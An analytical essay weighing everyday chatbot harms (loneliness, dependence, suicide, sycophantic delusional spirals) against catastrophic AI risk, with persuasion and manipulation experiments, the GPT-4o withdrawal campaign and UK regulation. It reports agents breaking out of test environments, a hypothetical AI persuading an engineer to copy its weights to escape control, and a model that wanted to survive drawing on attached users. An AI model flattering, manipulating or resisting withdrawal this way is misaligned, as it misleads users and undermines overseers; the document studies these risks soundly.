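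A tenth of a standard deviation is a change that hardly any individual would notice, but across many people it could add up to a very large harm. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and the loneliest 10% of people count as seriously lonely. If everyone became less lonely by this amount, the share above the same threshold would fall to about 8.4%. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be nearly 20 million fewer seriously lonely people. This isn't an estimate of the real effect, because 625 paid Americans can't represent the world and users who gave up AI would also lose any benefits they get from it.

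Studies of companions built to comfort people have had mixed results. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an app company's review of the evidence, Moen (2026) describes short experiments in which one session with an AI companion reduced loneliness by roughly the same amount as a conversation with another human. Researchers who followed over 2,000 adults for a year found that heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and that loneliness predicted heavier use, so the effect may run in both directions.

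SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial of nearly 300 first-year students, led by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. Some students texted a fellow student they had never met, some chatted daily with an AI designed to be a very supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely. The AI did no better or worse than the journal, so the trial is evidence that the AI didn't help, not that it caused harm.

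### Attachment, addiction and the benefits of companions

People who argue that the harms are severe often use the language of addiction. A team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo checked whether the research justified that language in a review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, explains the tests they applied for attachment and addiction. Attachment, in the strict psychological sense, means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Addiction means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm.

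The reviewers examined 12 studies of chatbots and robots and concluded that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction. They found that involvement varied widely and that no single path led from warm feelings to a disorder.

Their review is modest evidence. They did not try to find every relevant study, and they had to reconstruct their selection because the original search records were lost. More importantly, a study that never measured loss of control can't show that users kept control. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at parting and the wish to talk problems over with the AI, which correspond to two of the four signs of attachment, but their trial did not test for addiction. The findings of the review and the trial are therefore compatible.

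The severity argument also doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Someone who has stopped seeing friends is worse off whatever a clinician calls it. However, researchers know a good deal about the damage that gambling and drugs do, and the review rules out assuming that chatbots do similar damage just because users speak of withdrawal.

Attachment to an AI companion may not be harmful. According to Harvard D3, the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas thinks these companions are unusually good at triggering people's instinct to attach. But he distinguishes secure attachment from dysfunctional attachment, which can cause anxiety when a companion responds inconsistently.

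Many users report benefits. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely and 90% also felt moderate to high social support from the app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) cites research in which users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. It also warns that people who already have mental health problems may be more likely to download a companion. That possibility also weakens much of the evidence of harm. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports a study in which the people who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, but people who are already struggling also have more to confide.

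If chatbots talk some people out of suicide, their net effect on deaths could be smaller than the lawsuits suggest, or they could even prevent more deaths than they cause. A government would need to know the net effect to decide whether to ban chatbots, but an institute can decide whether to study their failures without it, because a death that a better design could prevent is worth preventing even if chatbots save lives overall.

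Researchers have documented cases of the most serious outcomes but don't know how often they occur. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, write that early clinical observations suggest intensive use may, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, reports on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to outcomes including suicide. Such a link doesn't show how many of the people who died by suicide would have died without a chatbot.

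There is better evidence that chatbots handle some crises badly. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to help. This kind of failure is encouraging because a developer can more easily change how a model responds to distress than teach it to recognise distress.

### Why catastrophe might come first

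Everyday harms could be as bad as critics fear and still deserve lower priority than catastrophic risks, mainly because societies can learn from them. When a chatbot responds badly to a suicidal teenager who then dies, nothing can undo the death, but parents sue, journalists investigate and the company changes the model. If governments neglect the problem for two years and find that they were wrong, they can move staff and money to it.

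Some catastrophes would allow no such correction. If people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, or an engineered disease killed most of humanity, nobody could use the lesson to prevent the next case. The loss would also include everyone who would otherwise have been born later. An institute that wants to prevent such an event has to work before there are victims to study, as there are for chatbot dependence, and so before anyone can prove that the worry was justified.

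Doctors and university psychologists will notice some everyday harms without an AI safety institute's help, but hardly anyone outside AI companies can check whether an unreleased model would help someone build a weapon.

The danger has also become less hypothetical. In late 2023, models completed 9% of the cyber tasks that the UK AI Security Institute rated as apprentice level. Two years later they completed half, and one had completed tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Models had also outscored people with doctorates on the institute's biology questions. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Models' cyber abilities have grown considerably further in 2026.

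The change in how AI agents behave is more striking. At the end of 2025, techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the skills a model would need to act on its own were increasing, but that there was no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By October 2026, agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. None of this was a catastrophe, but less than a year earlier testers had not seen such behaviour outside controlled conditions.

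Irreversibility, the strongest part of this argument, applies to fewer dangers than its supporters sometimes suggest. A cyber-attack that shut hospitals for a week could kill many people, but the hospitals would reopen and their managers would learn from it. Governments also list fraud and child abuse among the security risks that AI safety institutes should study, and these, like everyday psychological harms, are common, serious and open to correction. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to put loss of control and engineered pandemics ahead of chatbot dependence, but not to put fraud ahead of it.

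Counting all future generations can also make the stakes so large that the slightest reduction in risk outweighs every other public good, including cancer research. Governments do not set budgets that way, and they would be unwise to start without some reason to believe that the spending reduces the risk. The institutes have partial evidence that their spending does. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to get around the safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold. Misuse is now harder, at least with that developer's model, but nobody can say how much this changes the probability of a pandemic.

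### A worked sum

A rough calculation shows what each side has to believe for its position to hold. Every input is an assumption, because no one has measured the rate of suicide linked to chatbots or the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe.

Suppose 1.2 billion people use chatbots, and each year 1 in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, dies by suicide after conversations with one. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 in 100,000, so this assumes that about one suicide in nine among users follows such conversations. Most of these people would have died anyway. If AI was decisive in a tenth of the cases, it caused 1,200 deaths a year. If research prevents a tenth of those, it saves 120 lives a year.

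Research that lowered the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people would save, on average, 10 million lives multiplied by the reduction. To match 120 lives a year, the same effort would have to cut the yearly probability by 0.0012 percentage points (120 divided by 10 million), for example from 0.1% to 0.0988%.

The same calculation can compare the size of the two problems before anyone tries to solve them. On these inputs, suicides alone, at 1,200 a year, match or exceed the catastrophe's average yearly toll only if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.012% (about 1 in 8,300) or lower. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe's average toll is 10,000 deaths a year, more than eight times the number of suicides.

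AI may also cause psychological harms milder than suicide. If it caused one user in 1,000 to lose the equivalent of 5% of a year of healthy life, the total loss would be 60,000 years annually. If research prevented a tenth of that loss, and each suicide prevented saves 40 years, the gain would equal preventing another 150 suicides. On these assumptions, the milder harms would matter more than the deaths.

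| Assumptions | Lives saved a year by work on everyday harms | Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in yearly probability needed to match, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 120 | 10 million | 0.0012 |
| 1 death per million users | 12 | 10 million | 0.00012 |
| AI decisive in half of cases | 600 | 10 million | 0.006 |
| Milder harms included | 270 | 10 million | 0.0027 |
| Low on everything: 1 death per million users, AI decisive in 1 in 20, research prevents 1 in 100 | 0.6 | 10 million | 0.000006 |
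| High on everything: 3 deaths per 100,000 users, AI decisive in 3 in 10, research prevents 3 in 10 | 3,240 | 10 million | 0.0324 |
| Smaller catastrophe | 120 | 1 million | 0.012 |
| Catastrophe kills nearly everyone | 120 | 8 billion | 0.0000015 |

None of the low or high inputs is absurd, yet they produce estimates ranging from fewer than one to more than 3,000 lives saved a year. The size of the catastrophe makes an even bigger difference, so two people who agree about everything to do with chatbots could still disagree about the budget if one fears human extinction and the other fears a very bad pandemic.

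Better research could narrow the range for everyday harms. Coroners could record chatbot use, companies could release figures on conversations about suicide, and a trial could test whether a new design leads more users to seek help. The reduction in catastrophic risk, shown in the last column, is much harder to check. If an institute spends £10 million on safeguards and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the money lowered the probability by 0.001 points, by a full point or not at all. The true reduction may be large, but any confident claim about its size rests on judgement, and officials can't use the calculation to audit the choice afterwards.

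Some disagreements would remain even if every number were known. The calculation counts each death equally, whether it is one of 120 or one of 10 million. Many people would put extra weight on avoiding a disaster that destroys a whole society, while others think a government owes more to children whom products are already harming than to the victims of an event that may never happen. Counting future generations would overwhelmingly favour work on preventing extinction, but whether to count them is an ethical question.

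The sum also assumes that the same effort achieves the same amount on any problem. The first few researchers on a neglected problem tend to find the easy improvements, so they achieve more than the hundredth researcher on a crowded one. An institute with nobody working on suicidal users might therefore save more lives by moving one person to that problem than by adding another to a large cyber team, even if cyber-attacks are the greater danger. The benefit would shrink as more people moved, which counts against moving another fifty.

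## Whether everyday harms can serve as a test bed for larger persuasion risks

In the worked sum, everyday harms and catastrophes compete for the same staff. People who make the test-bed argument think the two overlap, because studying everyday harms now yields evidence and methods for larger persuasion risks later. A researcher who finds out why a lonely man trusts his chatbot's advice may also learn how an AI system could talk an engineer into helping it escape. If they are right, even an institute that cared only about catastrophes would have a reason to study companion apps.

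### The argument and its advocates

The argument rests on four premises:

- Everyday influence and large-scale influence work through the same mechanisms.
- Researchers can measure the everyday form now.
- Their findings will still hold for stronger systems and higher stakes.
- The methods and institutions they build for everyday harms will also be useful against larger ones.

Methods for studying everyday harms could transfer to larger persuasion risks even if the mechanisms differ. A team that knows how to recruit thousands of people, get ethical approval and give each person a slightly different model can use those skills to study almost any kind of influence. Findings are harder to transfer because they depend on what the two kinds of influence have in common.

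Gausen, whose team at the UK institute ran most of the relevant experiments, calls influence over humans "foundational" to other threats. An AI system trying to escape human control may need a person's help, for instance to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer. Even good technical defences can fail if the system can influence that person. Gausen also argues that different kinds of influence combine in practice. A system might use its rapport with someone to persuade them, or lie to win them over. If so, emotional attachment is a risk to security as well as to the user's wellbeing.

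Other supporters say the goal is to protect people's control over their own beliefs and actions. They expect AI to harm children, old people and the mentally ill first, then more of the population as models improve, and they expect the same independent testing to protect both groups. They also see political advantages in starting with present harms. In 2025, child-safety groups in the United States helped defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and they might support stronger testing of chatbots too. That is a good reason to form an alliance, but it doesn't depend on whether findings about teenagers apply to an escaping AI.

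### What moved opinions in the *Science* study

The UK institute's persuasion study is the best evidence that researchers can measure influence precisely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

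The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. Conversations with a model had much more effect than a written message from the same model. A month after talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the original change.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion, in points |
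|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| Further training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Further training for persuasion, leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The persuasion training used a reward model, a second AI system that had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

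Persuasive models made many checkable claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up produced more of them without making it more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable ones.

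The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective settings could move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Researchers can measure this kind of influence, down to effects of less than a point. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues gives much less support to the premise that everyday harms and larger persuasion risks share mechanisms. Facts persuaded people, while personal tailoring made little difference, and appeals to people's moral values worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Emotional dependence seems to work through warmth and constant availability, which have little to do with the number of facts in a reply. A delusion that a chatbot supports with pages of apparent evidence is closer to what the study measured.

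Their results also show that findings can carry over poorly to stronger systems. Among open models that had all received the same further training, persuasion rose by 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in computing. Among the companies' own models, the rise was 0.3 points, and the margin of error included zero. Predictions based on the open models would probably have overstated the effect of size on the leading ones. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. The general finding that training matters more than size may hold for longer than the specific numbers.

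### Games of deception

In another set of experiments, about 16,000 people played social deduction games, in which players try to find out what others are hiding. The researchers rewarded players for withholding information if the player they were talking to was an AI. Gausen reports that the AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but gives no figure for their advantage over human players, which could be small or very large.

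The games come closer than political debate to the dangers that worry security officials. A bank employee who must not give a password to a machine posing as a colleague is in much the same position as the players, and so is someone talking to a fake admirer on a dating site. One method could also most easily serve both purposes here, because the institute's test of whether models admit to being AI already covers scams as well as companions.

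However, players who gave away a secret lost only a game, and no one had trained them to protect it. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) provides some evidence about information people have a real interest in protecting. Chatbots that researchers had designed to extract personal data got people to reveal up to 12.5 times as much of it. This makes it less likely that the institute's result applies only to games. Neither experiment provides much evidence about emotional dependence, because a chatbot can trick someone into giving up a secret without forming a lasting bond.

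### How an agreeable chatbot can mislead an ideal reasoner

A chatbot can also lead people into false beliefs without trying to persuade them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a simple loop between a chatbot whose only goal is to agree and a user who reasons perfectly from what she hears.

Suppose the user begins with no idea whether vaccines are safe, so she gives each answer a probability of 50%. In the model, vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

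1. The user voices an opinion, choosing it in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot decides what to report. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two pieces at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents evidence if it has to.
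4. The user updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability.

A user who trusts the chatbot treats each report as an honest sample. One report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds on that belief by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), raising her confidence in it from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice the false belief in the next round, and the chatbot is more likely to support it. Once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12, she is over 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

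Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the simulated users almost never became convinced of the falsehood. Such spirals were clearly more common when even a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and when all of them were, half the users became convinced. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals, so agreement did harm beyond that of false information.

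Making the chatbot tell the truth helps, but does not solve the problem. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports her claim, and a sycophantic chatbot will report that one. An impartial chatbot would give her misleading evidence only 40% of the time. Once the user is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, the average report from a chatbot that always flatters but never lies pushes her further from the truth. Three more misleading reports than accurate ones are enough to take her past that point.

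Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who know that the chatbot may be flattering them and try to work out how often. These users spiral much less often and easily spot extreme flattery. But moderate flattery still misleads some of them, and they find it harder to catch a chatbot that selects true facts than one that invents facts. The researchers compare this to a known result in economics that a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can win more convictions even from a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Among real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, both came to suspect flattery but kept talking to them.

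The simulated user hears only from the chatbot. A friend or a newspaper would give her evidence that the chatbot had not selected, which may be why isolation is so dangerous. The model also can't predict how many real people will spiral. It is useful for the test-bed argument because it describes a weakness that better reasoning alone does not remove, so there is little reason to expect clever or powerful people to be immune.

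The obvious objection is that a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in whichever direction they already lean, while a manipulator seeks a particular result, often from someone who leans the other way. A model could be very agreeable and very bad at changing a minister's mind. Training a model to flatter less would also do nothing to stop a propagandist from using it to argue a chosen position.

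Supporters can reply that only the third step would have to change. A manipulative chatbot would report whatever most strengthened one fixed belief, regardless of what the user said. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate this, but the user would still be updating on evidence that someone else had selected. The *Science* study is consistent with this, since the persuasive models relied on large numbers of mostly accurate facts, and a fact-checker would miss much of the selection. The reply suggests that sycophancy and deliberate manipulation exploit the same weakness in people, but not that they involve the same AI behaviour. An institute could therefore learn something about manipulation from studies of how users respond to selected evidence, but it might learn very little from a model's sycophancy score.

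### From small stakes to large ones

Google DeepMind has tested how well results from one topic or country apply to others. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards. The researchers instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and gave others a hidden goal but told them not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small cash bonus.

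On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but neither clearly increased donations. In the investment task, people who talked to the AI were more likely to stake their bonus. In the health task, the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds about which supplement was better, but neither version clearly changed what they did. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

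These differences seriously weaken the premise that findings carry over. If a result about investments does not hold for food supplements, with the same model and similar participants, we can't assume it will hold for a general deciding whether to launch an attack.

The researchers also compared how often the model used manipulative tactics with how well it persuaded people. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. But the two versions were about equally persuasive. An institute that relied on a simple count of guilt trips and scare stories in transcripts would have rated the instructed version as far more dangerous.

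Opinions on a familiar and important choice also seem harder to move than opinions on an unfamiliar policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is far less than the 26.5 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for their most persuasive system, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

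Outside experiments, the effects may be smaller still. In the week before the 2024 general election, about 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to look into election issues, according to AISI. When the institute compared chatbots with ordinary internet searches, both improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. These chatbots had no instructions to persuade, so persuasive ones could still be harmful, but the result shows that a model's ability to persuade in a trial is a poor guide to its current effect on the public.

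Everyday and large-scale influence may differ even more over time, because an unreliable adviser may lose influence while a companion gains it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports 2025 experiments in which models could beat people who were paid to persuade, but participants complied less often once repeated conversations had exposed the AI as unreliable. In the institute's month-long trial of relationships with AI, attachment grew even as people's enjoyment faded.

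All these experiments are limited by their participants, most of whom were paid volunteers with little at stake. The targets of a serious attack might be officials or engineers with training and colleagues to consult. Payment does not fully explain why participants kept talking, since those in the *Science* study could have stopped after two exchanges and still collected their fee, but they continued for seven on average. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy arguments with a chatbot outside a survey.

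Average effects can also understate the danger, because an attacker may need to persuade only one unusually susceptible employee. If each employee independently had a 1 in 200 chance of giving in, an AI that approached 1,000 of them would have a better than 99% chance of persuading at least one. Studies of everyday harm could be useful here, because they already have to look for unusually vulnerable people.

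### Doubts about hyper-persuasion

Some people in the AI safety field doubt that an AI could ever reliably talk people into disastrous acts. People have been trying to manipulate each other for thousands of years, and most techniques have small effects that fade. Political advertising usually changes few votes. People who agree to a request often fail to follow through, as the health experiment also suggests. An AI planning a takeover would be unwise to rely on a particular person doing as they were told.

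There is good reason to think people are hard to manipulate, since anyone strangers could easily talk into harming themselves would have been at a great disadvantage throughout human history. But this applies mainly to short encounters with people we have no reason to trust. Friends and partners influence us far more, and an AI companion that someone has talked to every night for a year may be closer to a partner than to a stranger.

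The sceptics' objection weakens the case for spending much on tests of brief persuasion, including some of the institute's own, but it leaves long relationships as the more plausible source of danger. Several sceptics want more research on dependence, mainly because it harms users. An institute could follow their advice without accepting the test-bed argument.

### When better tests help manipulators

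Researchers want simulated users that react to a chatbot as real people do. A good simulation would let an institute test every new model for harms within hours, but it would also let a propagandist try thousands of messages and keep the ones that persuade people.

The *Science* study used a reward model, in effect a simulation of human reactions, to make a small open model as persuasive as a leading one. The researchers wanted to find out how dangerous such training could be, and they published their code. Anyone copying the method would still need thousands of conversations with real people, but would know that it was likely to work.

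One reply is that the companies best placed to manipulate people don't need simulations. A company with hundreds of millions of users can try different responses on them and see which ones keep people longest. An outside tester doesn't have those users, so simulations help the tester more. This argument is convincing for large companies but not for fraudsters or small propaganda outfits, who, like the institutes, lack users to test on.

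Simulations also seem more likely to capture a person's next reply than the effect of a year of companionship. This limitation matters less to a manipulator who wants quick results than to a researcher studying dependence. The sensible course is to publish what a test found but restrict the parts that would help someone train a more manipulative model. The UK institute already withholds details of its methods for some high-risk tests.

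### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend or a therapist. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again, despite another campaign, after reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

This event is the most suggestive evidence so far for the test-bed argument. Users' ordinary attachment to GPT-4o appears to have changed a company's decision about which model to run. That could have happened without GPT-4o wanting to survive or asking its users for help. If a company had to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous, attached users might resist in the same way, and a model that did want to survive would already have users inclined to defend it.

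This event is hard to study as a natural experiment because OpenAI removed the model for everyone who used ChatGPT's ordinary menu at about the same time, which left no good comparison group. (A natural experiment is an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can study it somewhat like a trial.) Some users also thought GPT-5 was worse at their work, and others objected to losing, without warning, a product they had paid for. An outsider can't tell how much of the pressure came from attachment, or whether OpenAI responded to the pressure or to the prospect of cancelled subscriptions.

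The second withdrawal weakens the more alarming interpretation. Attached users campaigned again and lost, apparently because there were too few of them to matter commercially. Still, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people, and a company with more to lose might have decided differently.

OpenAI could get much better evidence from such events by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups of users on different dates, with fair warning and support, and recording who complained, cancelled or sought help. If the people who had confided most in the model were also the most likely to campaign for it, even after accounting for how much they used it at work, attachment would be a plausible cause.

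GPT-4o provides one other hint of a connection. Its March 2025 version was the most persuasive model in the *Science* study, and a later version inspired the campaign. Perhaps some of the training that made GPT-4o persuasive also made it easy to become attached to. With a single model this may well be coincidence, but researchers could check whether people generally become most attached to the most persuasive models.

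### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind put persuasion

The leading companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs with catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking the most dangerous capabilities, originally covered persuasion alongside cyber-attacks, weapons and autonomous AI. OpenAI removed persuasion from the April 2025 version and instead addresses it through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

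OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harms that are new, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible. Persuasion fits the last condition poorly, since it usually works slowly and people can change their minds back. The company tests its models for emotional reliance, but as part of routine safety testing.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of the tests the company reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

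| | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or manipulation in the framework for severe risks | Removed | Added, as harmful manipulation |
| Main concern | Misuse, such as political influence operations | Large-scale harm through changed beliefs and behaviour |
| Emotional dependence | Tested separately, as ordinary product safety | Outside the definition unless someone uses it to manipulate |

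Google DeepMind can already use a trial involving health supplements and a few dollars to inform a decision about severe risk, which is the kind of shared method that supporters of the test-bed argument want. OpenAI would treat the same trial as evidence about a less serious problem, but it still has to assess harmful manipulation because it, like Google DeepMind, has signed the EU's code of practice.

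In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, largely because of tests of political opinion. Those tests were designed for large-scale persuasion and missed the everyday form of influence that mattered most. They did not predict that people would campaign to keep the model. There is no obvious reason why a test of everyday influence would be better at predicting large-scale persuasion.

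### What would show that findings carry over

The most direct check is to predict, before a new model comes out, how persuasive it will be compared with older models when people have more to lose. An institute would base the prediction on cheap tests and low-stakes trials, publish it, and then run a higher-stakes trial, such as a carefully supervised investment task with a month's savings at risk. If the predicted rankings held for several generations of models and in more than one country, it would be reasonable to apply low-stakes findings to higher-stakes persuasion. If the predictions did no better than assuming that every model was equally persuasive, the test-bed premise would have failed, at least for those tests.

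A second experiment could test whether attachment to an AI makes people more likely to do what it asks. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to a warm or a cold companion for a month, as in the institute's earlier trial. The companion would then ask everyone to do the same thing, such as hand over personal information or give up part of their payment for no good reason. With about 1,400 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 30% to 35%.

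If users complied more often with the warm companion, everyday attachment would be a route to manipulation, and the result would directly support Gausen's claim that the forms of influence combine. If the two groups complied equally often, within a narrow margin of error, an institute would have little reason to treat companionship as a step toward larger dangers. It would then have to justify research on dependence by the harm that dependence does to users.

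Remedies need to be tested separately, because a protection against everyday harms may not work against deliberate persuasion, even when both exploit the same weakness. Turning a user's statements into questions makes chatbots less sycophantic, and researchers could test whether it also weakens a model instructed to persuade. If it did, work on everyday harms would have produced a defence against the larger risk. Giving users independent evidence seems more likely to work against both, since it would break the loop in Chandra's model whether the chatbot was flattering them or pursuing a goal of its own.

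## Which public body should do the work, and where the line could be drawn

A government could protect people from harmful chatbots without involving an AI safety institute, so an argument for state action doesn't by itself show that an institute should do the work. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans calls for state action but asks for nothing from the UK institute. It wants ministers to bring every chatbot under online safety law and to shorten the waits for mental health treatment that leave people relying on chatbots. It also wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to monitor emotional dependence and the harm to users when a company suddenly withdraws a chatbot.

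The argument for an institute therefore rests largely on what other public bodies can't do, which in Britain depends on the law as much as on expertise.

### The Online Safety Act and its gaps

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament designed mainly for social media and search engines. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. A companion app that offers private chats with a single character could easily meet all three conditions.

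General assistants are harder to classify because they search the web for only some answers. Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*, reported that Ofcom had admitted ChatGPT was in a grey area. A month later Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs that, as she understood her officials' work, the Act did not cover every chatbot.

Even a chatbot covered by the Act can do considerable psychological harm without its provider breaking the law. Woodhouse explains in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, that companies must protect everyone from illegal content and must also protect under-18s from some legal content, such as material that promotes eating disorders. A companion chatbot that tells an adult it will be miserable if she logs off has not produced illegal content. Bennett School's *AI companions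 are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) criticises the Act more broadly for treating "symptoms rather than the disease" by regulating what chatbots say and ignoring designs that make users believe the chatbot cares.

Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, a companion chatbot company, to find out whether its age checks kept children away from pornography. It was not investigating whether adults were becoming dependent on the service, which had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

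### New powers over chatbots

In February 2026 the UK government promised to make every chatbot provider obey the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, after people had used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make intimate images of others without their consent. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which followed in April, lets ministers make regulations extending the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). In June, Narayan confirmed in a parliamentary answer, *Internet* (2026), that ministers were using this power to bring unregulated chatbots under the illegal-content duties.

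This power can extend the Act to more chatbots, but not to more kinds of harm. Ministers can use it only against illegal content and the use of AI in certain serious crimes. It is also unclear which of the worst cases count as illegal. Samaritans counts content that encourages suicide among the illegal material that companies must prevent, while Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, describes such content from a chatbot as dangerous but not illegal. Encouraging suicide is a crime, but the offence requires intent, and it is hard to say whose intent a court should consider when a chatbot wrote the message.

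The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 covers more than illegal content, but only for children. Ministers can use it to make online services restrict children's access to particular features through age limits, time limits or curfews. In June 2026 Kendall announced plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role play. Other chat apps would have to check that a user was an adult before turning on sexually explicit features. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) notes that ministers were still considering what to do about therapy apps, and that critics thought the ban would miss general companion apps, where users can create a character and come to depend on it.

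A ban can also push teenagers towards less safe services. When Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, smaller developers set up services to attract them and advertised on social media. CMS, another law firm, describes such services as quick to build, cheap to run and generally far less safe.

The Department for Education has gone further than the June plans, but only for products used in schools and colleges. Under its standards, developers should not imply that a product has emotions, build products that cultivate personal relationships with pupils, or design conversations to prolong use. Microsoft's researchers look for several of the same behaviours in chatbot replies. The department's standards already contain much of what a general rule against chatbots seeking relationships with users would need, but they don't protect a pupil who opens a companion app at home.

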